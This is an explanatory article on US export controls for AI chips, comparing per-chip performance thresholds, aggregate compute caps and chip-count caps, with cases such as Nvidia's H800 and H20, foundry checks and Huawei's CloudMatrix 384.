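# What chip export controls should count: high-end chips, total computing power or number of chips

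## The rules and the three things they can count

An export control is a law that requires a seller to get its government's permission before sending certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the chips that companies use to train and run large AI models, first for sales to China and later for sales to many other countries. A rule of this kind can restrict each chip above a certain performance, the total computing power that a buyer or country may have, or the number of chips. The choice determines what a seller has to measure, what an official has to check, and how a buyer can get around the rule.

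### Licences and the agency that grants them

The permission is an export licence. For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses licences, and it also writes and enforces the regulations. Its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the act covers exports, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, so BIS still has authority over a chip after it leaves the United States.

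A seller looks up its product's code on the Commerce Control List, then checks the code against the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the combination calls for a licence, the seller applies, and BIS reviews the application together with other agencies. The regulations specify in advance how BIS will treat the application. Under a "presumption of denial" BIS will refuse in most cases, under a "presumption of approval" it will usually agree, and under case-by-case review it commits itself to neither. Nvidia, the top US exporter of AI chips to China, therefore has to apply before it can ship to a Chinese company, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains.

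BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that face extra licence requirements, and its officials check abroad how buyers use the goods. Those checks need the host government's cooperation. BIS's press release for the first chip rule, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), sets out what happens without it. If the host government has not allowed a check within 60 days of the request, BIS puts the company on a public Unverified List, and a further 60-day process can move it to the Entity List.

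### Why AI chips are on the list

The reasons BIS gave in 2022 were mostly about weapons and surveillance. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to improve autonomous military systems and to refine the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It was also using AI to monitor its own citizens. Four years later, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) puts more weight on the AI models themselves: enough computing power can train and run systems that help with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The 2026 text speaks of "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules say AI, because an executive order changed the official term.)

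The controls depend largely on what the hardware can do and who gets it. A ban on military use alone would be simpler, and BIS already had roughly similar controls on Americans' help to foreign weapons programmes. But BIS complained in 2022 that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it hard to tell which goods were for which purpose. This is even harder with AI chips, because the owner can change what a chip is used for by loading different software.

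### Chips, servers and racks

The main entries for advanced chips on the Commerce Control List are 3A090, which covers high-performance chips, and 4A090, which covers the computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them. Without 4A090, a seller could avoid the controls by building a chip into a machine before shipping it. BIS also claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American software or equipment. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a foreign-made 3A090 chip covered by the US rules stays covered after someone builds it into a board or server.

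A server is a complete computer, which in AI work usually holds several AI chips alongside ordinary processors, memory and networking. A rack is a cabinet of such equipment, and in some recent designs the whole rack works as one machine. It therefore matters which unit is counted, and a customs form that lists a hundred servers does not by itself give the number of chips inside. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, once said that the company's Grace Blackwell platform weighed nearly two tons and could not fit into a backpack. Reuters points out that servers instead go through third countries and intermediary companies.

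"One chip" needs a definition, because manufacturers can put several pieces of silicon in one package, or several packages on one board. For its performance test, BIS adds up their performance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a seller must calculate performance at the highest level of integration, up to and including the circuit board. This prevents sellers from getting under a performance limit by splitting a chip into smaller pieces. A limit on the number of chips would still need a rule for whether a package with two pieces of silicon counts as one chip or two.

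### Whose chips the rules restrict

The rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of them as of November 2026, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela. Hong Kong counts as part of China but Macau does not, so the rules often refer to "Country Group D:5 or Macau". Direct sales to these places face a presumption of denial, except for some lower-performance chips going to China and Macau, which are reviewed case by case.

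Since October 2023 the controls have also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. In CSET's example, an exporter needs a licence to send an Nvidia H100 to a German subsidiary of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, but not to send one to a German firm.

For a long time the rules contained much less about remote access, where a Chinese company rents computing power in someone else's data centre and never receives a chip. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. Regulators setting any limit on a company's total computing power must decide whether to include rented power.

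### Operations, and operations per second

FLOP and FLOP per second are easy to confuse. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The number of FLOP measures how much calculation someone has done, and FLOP per second measures how fast hardware can do it, so the two are related like distance and speed.

The January 2025 rule used both total operations and operations per second. It restricted exports of model weights (the numbers that a model has learned in training) if training had taken more than 10^26 operations and the developer had not published the weights. Its hardware limits, like those in every other US chip rule, were based on operations per second. The regulations express this rate as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works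 on.

*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the law firm Perkins Coie, equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. For 16-bit numbers, that is close to 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, one chip would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, a thousand chips would need a little over three years, and ten thousand would need about four months. Real training runs would take longer because they do not keep every chip at its peak.

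So a limit on hardware delays a developer but does not put any amount of calculation out of reach. Three years is a very long delay in AI, and a developer held to a thousand chips would be far behind by the end of it. Counting operations also relies on different evidence from counting hardware. An outsider would mostly depend on the developer's records to establish whether a past training run crossed 10^26 operations, while hardware is at least a physical thing that somebody bought and plugged in.

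Because TPP figures run into the millions, people often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), repeating a calculation by TechCrunch, equates the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP to about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Both chips have the same TPP because the measure leaves out memory, which is better on the newer H200.

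H100-equivalents are useful because a count of chips alone can mislead. According to Reuters, licensing data released by a congressional committee show that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If every chip had the computing power of an H200, they would equal about 900,000 H100-equivalents. If half of them had only a fifth of that power, the total would be about 540,000.

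### Three kinds of limit

A per-chip threshold is a performance level that determines whether an exporter needs a licence for a given chip model. An aggregate cap limits the total computing power of the controlled chips that someone holds, receives or makes available to others. A headcount cap limits the number of chips, regardless of how powerful each one is.

Suppose a strong chip has 15,800 TPP, like the H100, and a weak one has a tenth of that. The per-chip threshold in the table, 4,800 TPP, is the one BIS has used since 2022. The two caps are hypothetical, and the aggregate cap here counts every chip.

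| | 1,000 weak chips | 1,000 strong chips | 10,000 weak chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 1.58 million TPP | 15.8 million TPP | 15.8 million TPP |
| Per-chip threshold of 4,800 TPP | no licence needed | licence needed | no licence needed |
| Aggregate cap of 10 million TPP | under the cap | over the cap | over the cap |
| Headcount cap of 5,000 chips | under the cap | under the cap | over the cap |

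The headcount cap treats a thousand weak chips the same as a thousand strong ones, though the strong chips have ten times the computing power. The threshold and the aggregate cap both distinguish between them. In the last column, ten thousand weak chips have as much total computing power as a thousand strong ones, so the aggregate cap counts them the same, but the threshold doesn't cover weak chips no matter how many are bought.

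Actual US caps are less thorough than the one in the table because they leave out chips below a per-chip performance threshold. Where the January 2025 rule limited a company's computing power, it added up only chips that met the performance test in 3A090, according to Perkins Coie. The November 2026 licence requirement likewise applies to items under 3A090 and 4A090. The weak chip in the example falls below 1,600 TPP, the lowest performance threshold CSET describes for 3A090, so a seller could ship ten thousand of them without a licence under either entry.

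### The rules by date

Five rules matter for what follows.

- October 2022: BIS creates 3A090 and 4A090 and requires a licence to send the chips and computers they cover to China, using a per-chip threshold.
- October 2023: BIS rewrites the threshold to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under it, and extends the controls to 43 more countries and to companies with headquarters in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever they operate.
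- January 2025: the "AI Diffusion Rule" introduces a worldwide licence requirement, aggregate caps for countries and companies, and the control on model weights. BIS never enforces it.
- January 2026: BIS moves the H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China and Macau, with a limit on volume relative to US sales.
- November 2026: BIS requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that supplies more than a set total of computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. It also adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and repeals the January 2025 rule.

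The January 2025 rule took effect immediately, but BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources* (2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of it. In May 2025, days before that deadline, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* shows that the older controls stayed in force. But nothing replaced the caps for a year and a half, and Reuters reports that data centres multiplied in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent chips that they could not import.

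The November 2026 rule is an "interim final rule", which binds exporters while BIS is still collecting comments. It took effect on 19 November, and comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The law firm advises companies to comment on the size of the cap and the method of adding up separate sites, both of which BIS could still change.

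### What a limit has to do

The question is which of these quantities BIS can enforce, and whether enforcing it achieves the aim.

Performance is the easiest to check. A laboratory can test a sample of chips to establish whether the model stays under the performance limit, and the January 2026 rule makes exporters pay for such a test before they ship. A laboratory can't measure the total computing power available to a Chinese company. An official would have to know which data centres serve the company, what hardware they contain and who owns each of their customers. The November 2026 rule relies on exporters for much of this, by having them ask data centres how they check their customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a data centre cannot or will not give enough information, the exporter counts as knowing about a forbidden use. This gives exporters a strong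 reason to ask, but the answers may still be false. Counting chips requires no laboratory, but someone has to find every chip.

However, BIS now says it is worried about computing power on a scale that can train or run advanced models, and the total is the closest of the three measures to that concern. A limit on each chip's performance addresses it only to the extent that buyers cannot make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Even then, limiting computing power would not necessarily limit its use for weapons and military planning. After the October 2023 update, CSET called it an open question how far the controls would slow China's use of large AI systems for those purposes.

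## How a per-chip threshold decides which chips are controlled

An exporter can usually apply a per-chip threshold with a data sheet and a calculator. The exporter works out the total processing performance (TPP) of a chip model and checks a few other specifications. The result applies to every chip of that model, whether the customer wants ten or a hundred thousand. Setting the threshold is harder, because BIS has to choose specifications that separate the chips it worries about from the rest, and chip designers can adjust their designs to avoid the controls.

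### Calculating TPP

BIS set out the formula in October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist largely of this step repeated. Data sheets conventionally count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, which is why the formula starts with a 2. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, or of the larger one if their sizes differ. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process.

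For the H100, National Law Review (2026) gives a TPP of 15,832. At 8 bits this corresponds to 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates:

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed, but the numbers are twice as long, so the TPP is the same. Without the bit length in the formula, the chip would look twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16. BIS gives a similar example for the 4,800 threshold, which a chip reaches with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16.

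The exporter has to use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, even if no real program ever reaches it. The only advertised speed that BIS leaves out is the higher one that some chips get from skipping zeros in "sparse" matrices. The 2022 version of the rule was vaguer. Companies told BIS that there were several ways to do the calculation, and BIS agreed that its instructions weren't good enough.

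When a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest TPP. This makes no real difference for the H100, but it can for newer chips that also do 4-bit arithmetic. Such a chip has a higher TPP at 4 bits than at 8 only if it is more than twice as fast at 4 bits. For example, a chip that performs 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 13,500 trillion at 4 bits has a TPP of 36,000 by the 8-bit figure and 54,000 by the 4-bit figure, so the exporter must use 54,000.

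National Law Review estimates the same totals for Nvidia's B200 and B300, two successors to the H100. A faster 4-bit mode could alone explain the difference between the two chips, but the estimates are rough, and an exporter would have to recalculate the totals from Nvidia's published speeds at each bit length. Developers have mostly used 4-bit numbers to run finished models, so a faster 4-bit mode could raise a chip's TPP a lot without making it much better at training.

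### Interconnect speed and the H800

In October 2022 BIS combined the performance threshold with a second test, interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. A chip needed a licence only if it was high on both. This made some sense because a developer training a large model divides the work among thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results, and slow connections leave them idle. Selling a fast chip with slow connections might therefore have seemed tolerable.

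If a chip must meet both criteria to be controlled, a designer has to reduce only one of them, and will pick the one that customers miss least. CSET notes that Nvidia designed its chips for China around the interconnect limit. One of these chips, the H800, was on the market for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it. IFP, a think tank that wants tighter controls, describes the H800 as a slightly modified H100.

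When BIS revised the rule in October 2023, it said it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already restricted. According to IFP, the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 and R1 models, which surprised many American policymakers, largely on H800s and H20s. So the slower connections were not much of an obstacle, at least for a developer with good engineers.

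### Performance density

BIS dropped interconnect speed in October 2023 and kept 4,800 TPP as the main threshold. That threshold alone would still have let a buyer use a larger number of slightly weaker chips. BIS could have lowered it to 1,600, but CSET points out that this would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. BIS therefore added a lower tier that depends on performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of its die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more computing power into each square millimetre and usually use less electricity for the same computing power, so density roughly indicates how modern a chip is.

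For chips that a company designs or markets for data centres, the October 2023 thresholds work as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment under 3A090 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | full licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | full licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | notification |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | notification |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | below 1.6 | none |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | below 3.2 | none |
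| below 1,600 | any | none |

"Notification" refers to a licence exception for weaker chips. The exporter tells BIS about a planned sale to China or another arms-embargoed country, and BIS has 25 days to object.

BIS wrote that the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller data-centre chips into something as powerful as the restricted ones. An H100-class chip with a TPP of 15,832 and 800 square millimetres of logic silicon would have a density of about 20, but it is controlled whatever its density because its TPP is above 4,800. If the designer cut it into four equal chips and sold them separately, each would have 3,958 TPP, which is under 4,800, but the density would still be about 20, so each would still need a full licence. If the designer cut it into ten, each would have 1,583 TPP, just below the lowest tier, and would need no licence under 3A090. The density test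 therefore makes the workaround less convenient, since the buyer has to connect ten chips instead of using one, and may not be able to do that at scale.

The area used in the calculation includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in chips made at about 16 nanometres or below. According to CSET, a Commerce Department official clarified that the whole die counts, including the caches that store data close to the circuits, but that separate stacks of memory do not. A designer can therefore lower a chip's density by adding cache or leaving part of the silicon idle, though this wastes expensive silicon.

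Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt below 4,800 TPP and need only the notification above it. CSET gives the example of Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip that an exporter could send to China through this faster procedure. The rest of the test is numerical, but to decide whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centres, BIS looks at features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket and at how the company advertises the chip.

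### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. IFP classifies it under 3A991 or 4A994, which have lighter controls, rather than under 3A090. A data-centre chip classified this way falls into one of the last three rows of the table, so the H20's TPP was below 4,800, less than a third of the H100's.

A designer can reach those rows by disabling part of a large chip, which lowers its TPP without changing its die area. A chip with 800 square millimetres of logic silicon and a TPP of 2,350 has a performance density of about 2.9, which is low enough that it needs no licence under 3A090. The 2023 rule was therefore effective at restricting small, efficient chips but allowed some large, slow ones.

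The H20 was slow at arithmetic, but neither TPP nor density measures memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 50 gigabytes and the memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes per second, the chip can read them 100 times per second, so one user gets at most 100 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic is. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data, often limits how fast a chip can do inference (running a model).

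According to IFP, the H20 was about 20 percent faster at inference than the H100, which Nvidia couldn't sell to China. IFP was campaigning against the H20, and the comparison depends on the workload. When a chip serves many users at once, it can read the weights once for all of them, and arithmetic becomes the limit again. Still, even rough equality with the H100 would mean the threshold had failed to restrict inference.

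Inference had also become more important since BIS wrote the rule. IFP points out that developers use it to generate training data and to do reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. Models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 also give better answers when they use more computation on each question. So a rule aimed at training covered less and less of what developers needed chips for.

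IFP estimated in 2025 that China already had roughly a million H20s, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million more for over $16 billion. The H20 also contains high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that manufacturers stack next to an AI chip's logic die. In December 2024 BIS had restricted sales of certain types of this memory, so Chinese companies could not freely import them as separate components. According to IFP, the control did not apply once a manufacturer had packaged the memory with a processor.

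In April 2025, the government introduced a licence requirement for the H20. It based the requirement on an older restriction on supplying chips for supercomputers in China, which also covers less powerful chips, rather than on the H20's performance. IFP had recommended this approach. It calculated that a facility could hold about 2,700 H20s before it counted as a supercomputer, so the three companies would have needed almost 500 separate data centres to comply. IFP also thought Tencent had probably broken the restriction already, since Tencent's own reports suggested it had used H20s to train a large model. Shortly after IFP published its paper, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it H20 exports violated the supercomputer restriction.

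So BIS used a rule about how many chips a customer would put in one place to stop a chip that the threshold had allowed. IFP wanted a more general fix, and suggested either restricting all data-centre chips packaged with controlled memory or adding memory bandwidth to the threshold. It preferred the bandwidth option in one respect, because BIS could adjust a number more easily than a definition.

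### The January 2026 limits

In January 2026, BIS adopted memory bandwidth, but only as one of two technical conditions, along with TPP, for its new case-by-case review of licence applications. Chips above the October 2023 thresholds still need a licence for China and Macau.

Under the regulation, BIS offers case-by-case review only for chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. (DRAM is the standard kind of working memory, and includes high-bandwidth memory.) It puts all other applications under a presumption of denial. Neither a chip with 15,000 TPP and a bandwidth of 7,000 nor one with 22,000 TPP and a bandwidth of 5,000 would qualify for case-by-case review.

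This avoids the weakness of the 2022 test, which a designer could escape by lowering one specification. A chip now has to be under both limits before the exporter gets the easier review. But BIS did not make bandwidth a reason for requiring a licence, so a chip below the October 2023 thresholds, as the H20 was, still needs no licence under 3A090, however fast its memory is.

The limits are also generous. The TPP limit of 21,000 is more than four times the threshold for needing a licence, and the H200 is comfortably below that limit. National Law Review puts AMD's MI325X at 20,919, just under the limit, and the B200 at 36,000, far above it. BIS names the H200 and MI325X as examples, and it seems to have drawn the limits around products it had already decided to consider.

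A limit like this could encourage chipmakers to design another chip just below it. In its summary of the rule, BIS restricts the easier review to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. The amended regulation does not repeat that condition, but it limits sales to China in proportion to sales in the United States, so a chip designed only for China would have an allowance of zero. The applicant must also explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch. The easier review covers only exports from the United States, and the laboratory test must also take place there.

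The definition of memory bandwidth may still leave a gap. It covers all traffic between the chip and its memory, inside or outside the package, except traffic that goes over the chip's interconnect. That traffic counts as interconnect bandwidth, which the exporter has to report but BIS did not limit. A designer might therefore lower a chip's memory bandwidth figure by moving some memory traffic to the interconnect. BIS would see this in the application and could refuse it, but the numerical limits alone would not rule the chip out.

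### What a foundry can check

All of this assumes an accurate data sheet, but a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, often can't be sure it has one. The leading foundry for advanced chips is Taiwan's TSMC, and US rules apply to much of its production. If a Chinese company, or a shell company acting for one, orders a chip above the threshold, the foundry needs to know before it ships the finished chips.

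According to CSET, foundries lack the technology to screen customers' design files for TPP and performance density. They mostly rely on what customers tell them. The figures can also change after the silicon leaves the factory. A package with several dies has a higher TPP than any one of them, and a manufacturer may lower a single die's TPP by disabling part of it during testing and packaging.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to treat a chip with both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign that they had to investigate. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes why this did not work well enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the export-control threshold, and a customer could order a die just under the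 transistor limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Some contracts also prohibited the foundry from analysing the customer's design. IFP reports that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million advanced dies from TSMC through shell companies.

In January 2025 BIS therefore reversed the starting point. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export a logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, BIS presumes that the chip is a data-centre chip above the full-licence threshold. The foundry has to follow the rules for such a chip unless it can overcome the presumption. The January 2025 rule gave it three ways to do so:

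- The designer is on a list of companies that the government has approved, or meets conditions for temporary "authorized" status. The original list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. An authorized designer had to have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, have no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country, and supply information about itself that the foundry would pass on to BIS.
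- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
- A packaging company on a separate approved list makes the same attestation.

The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the die area by the number of transistors its manufacturing process can fit into a square millimetre. If the process fits 100 million, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors, which is under the limit, and a die of 400 square millimetres counts as 40 billion, which is over it. The foundry knows its own process and can measure the die, so the customer has little opportunity to lie about either.

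The presumption makes enforcement easier by replacing performance with things that a foundry can observe, but it is less accurate. An ordinary phone or laptop processor may have well over 30 billion transistors and be no use in an AI data centre, yet if its designer is unknown, the foundry would have to treat it as a restricted AI chip. The approved list spares established companies this problem by accepting their own statements of a chip's TPP and density, so whether a chip is restricted depends partly on whether BIS trusts its designer.

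From 13 April 2026, most chip designers would have needed a place on the approved list to have authorized status, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed the change shortly before that date. According to National Law Review, the November 2026 rule then gave foundries fewer ways to treat a chip as uncontrolled and added a licence requirement that depends on who designed the chip.

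### Fixed thresholds and improving chips

A fixed threshold of 4,800 TPP becomes stricter as chips improve. The H100's TPP is 3.3 times the threshold, and the B300's is 11 times, by National Law Review's estimate. Keeping the threshold fixed therefore widens the gap between the best chip China can buy without a licence and the best one sold elsewhere. If the purpose is to keep China behind, this helps, because the control tightens without any action by BIS.

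But ordinary products improve too, and by 2023 a gaming chip, the RTX 4090, already exceeded 4,800. BIS added the exemption for chips outside data centres partly to keep the lower tiers from catching more of them over time. CSET reported that the Biden administration expected to update the rules every year. BIS has to keep deciding which chips have become ordinary, and its decision in January 2026 was much more permissive than its decision in 2023.

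Revisions also take time, and buyers can stock up before they take effect. News of the planned restrictions on high-bandwidth memory leaked almost six months before BIS enacted them, and IFP writes that Huawei stockpiled a year's supply in that time. Chinese companies also had months to buy the H800 before BIS restricted it because it was useful for training.

Updating the thresholds more quickly would help with this, but they still would not limit quantity. As long as the H20 was below the threshold, exporters needed no permission under 3A090 to ship any number of them. IFP's case that the new orders were illegal rested mainly on their size, which the H20's TPP and density do not measure.

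## Whether many weaker chips can replace a few strong ones

A per-chip threshold does not limit how many chips a buyer can get, so it limits total computing power only if uncontrolled chips are poor substitutes for controlled ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) says that US chip controls assume someone can stop restricted buyers from combining weaker chips, but provide no way to do it. The supercomputer restriction that stopped the H20 forbids one kind of combination, but to enforce it, BIS has to find out how a buyer in China has connected its chips.

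Weaker chips don't have to work as well as the strong ones they replace. A buyer may be willing to pay more, use more electricity and wait longer, especially if a government is helping to pay. Whether the substitution is practical depends on how fast all three increase as the chips get weaker, which differs between training a model and running one.

### How many H20s replace 1,000 B300s

A fair comparison uses the same bit length for both chips. The newsletter article ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares chips at 8 bits. It puts the H20 at about 15 percent of the H200's speed and, citing the research institute Epoch AI, the B200 at about 2.5 times the H100's. The H100 and H200 are equally fast at arithmetic, so one B200 is worth

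2.5 / 0.15 ≈ 16.7 H20s

and 1,000 B200s are worth about 16,700. If the B300 is faster than the B200 only at 4 bits, which could explain the whole difference in their estimated TPP, then 1,000 B300s are also worth about 16,700 H20s. Dividing the B300's estimated TPP of 54,000 by the H20's, which is roughly 2,370, would give almost 23,000, but this probably compares one chip's 4-bit speed with the other's 8-bit speed.

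Power use can only be estimated roughly. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* allows 10 gigawatts for about 3.7 million chips in Nvidia's GB200 servers, which are from the same generation as the B200. That is about 2,700 watts per chip, or 2.7 megawatts for a thousand. The 16,700 H20s would stay within that total only if each used no more than about 160 watts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. If each needed 600 watts, which is an assumption and not a published figure, they would draw 10 megawatts, nearly four times as much.

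### Why training needs more than the minimum

The figure of 16,700 assumes that the chips only do arithmetic. In training they also have to communicate, which gets harder with more chips for two reasons.

The first obstacle is that a large model does not fit on one chip. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), so at 8 bits each they take up 671 gigabytes. Holding them takes at least nine H800s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 17 chips with half as much memory. Training needs much more memory. The chips that share a model must also constantly exchange intermediate results. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* that many operators keep the most demanding of this traffic inside a single server, where the connections are fastest. A model spread over more chips may no longer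 fit in one server.

The second is that developers usually train several copies of a model side by side. Each copy processes part of a batch of text, and the copies then combine what they have learned before starting the next batch. Larger batches would make these exchanges less frequent, but beyond what Epoch AI calls the critical batch size, adding text to a batch brings sharply diminishing returns. The largest batch used for DeepSeek V3 was 63 million tokens. That is 63,000 tokens per chip with 1,000 strong chips, but fewer than 3,800 with 16,700 weak ones. Each weak chip takes just as long to process its smaller share, and developers must synchronize almost 17 times as many chips.

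More chips also mean more failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a thousand chips have a failure about every nine hours and 16,700 have one about every half hour. In conventional training, one failed chip holds up all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) simulates this with the same failure rate, which is deliberately severe. The table shows how much of the cluster's time went into useful work.

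| Training method | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, unable to continue with fewer chips | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| One group, able to continue with fewer chips | 88% | 69% | 40% |
| Eight groups that train separately and combine results | 98% | 94% | 80% |

Going from 150,000 chips to 2.4 million is a sixteenfold increase, about what replacing B200s with H20s would require. With the second method, useful work falls from 88 to 40 percent, so the buyer would need more than twice as many weak chips as the sixteenfold ratio implies. With eight groups, it would need only about a fifth more. Nobody has trained a model on 2.4 million chips, and the result depends heavily on the assumed failure rate, but better software seems able to prevent much of this loss.

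Weak chips are good enough for models of a moderate size. IFP calculated that Tencent would have needed at least four months to train its Hunyuan-Large model without breaking the supercomputer restriction. IFP took this as evidence of a breach, but it also says that DeepSeek V3, a model of similar size, took four months to train. If the calculation is right, a cluster of about 2,700 H20s, with the arithmetic speed of only 400 H100s, might have been enough to train a large model in a tolerable time.

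### Running a model

Running a model is much easier to divide up. Users' questions are usually unrelated, so a company can answer them on separate groups of chips that never communicate. Each group must be able to hold the model and produce text quickly enough for the user. Once it can, doubling the number of groups doubles the number of users the company can serve. A chip failure affects only its own group.

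Replacing H100s with H20s may not take more chips if they are used for inference, which means running models. In 8-bit arithmetic, 1,000 H20s are worth about 150 H100s, but if the H20 is 20 percent faster at inference, as IFP estimated, they are worth about 1,200 for that task. ChinaTalk converts every chip to H100-equivalents by its arithmetic speed, though it accepts that the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at inference. Such a conversion could therefore understate the H20's inference capacity by a factor of eight.

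In reinforcement learning, some chips can run the model to generate answers while others update its weights. The chips generating answers can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, so they can work over slow connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, with more than 800 scattered machines or groups of machines generating answers. Generating answers used about four times as much computing power as the updates did. The same weaker chips have therefore become better substitutes as developers have moved more of their computing from initial training to reinforcement learning.

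### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. It connects 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips so closely that they can work as one computer. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 chips. The table's figure for the speed of Nvidia's rack comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

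| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Operations per second at 16 bits | 300 × 10^15 | about 180 × 10^15 |
| Total memory, relative to Nvidia's | 3.6 | 1 |
| Total memory bandwidth, relative to Nvidia's | 2.1 | 1 |
| Power, relative to Nvidia's | 4.1 | 1 |

Each Huawei chip is a little under a third as fast as an Nvidia chip, but Huawei's machine has more than five times as many chips, so it is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's. It also uses 4.1 times as much power, or about 2.5 times as much for the same amount of calculation. Including its share of the network, each Huawei chip uses about three-quarters as much power as an Nvidia chip.

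Connecting the chips takes a lot of hardware. Four of the 16 racks hold only switches, and the machine needs 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per AI chip, to convert electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia announced a 256-chip machine with similar optical connections in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable. Huawei's version seems to work well. Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, report that the data rate between chips in different servers is less than 3 percent lower than between chips in the same server.

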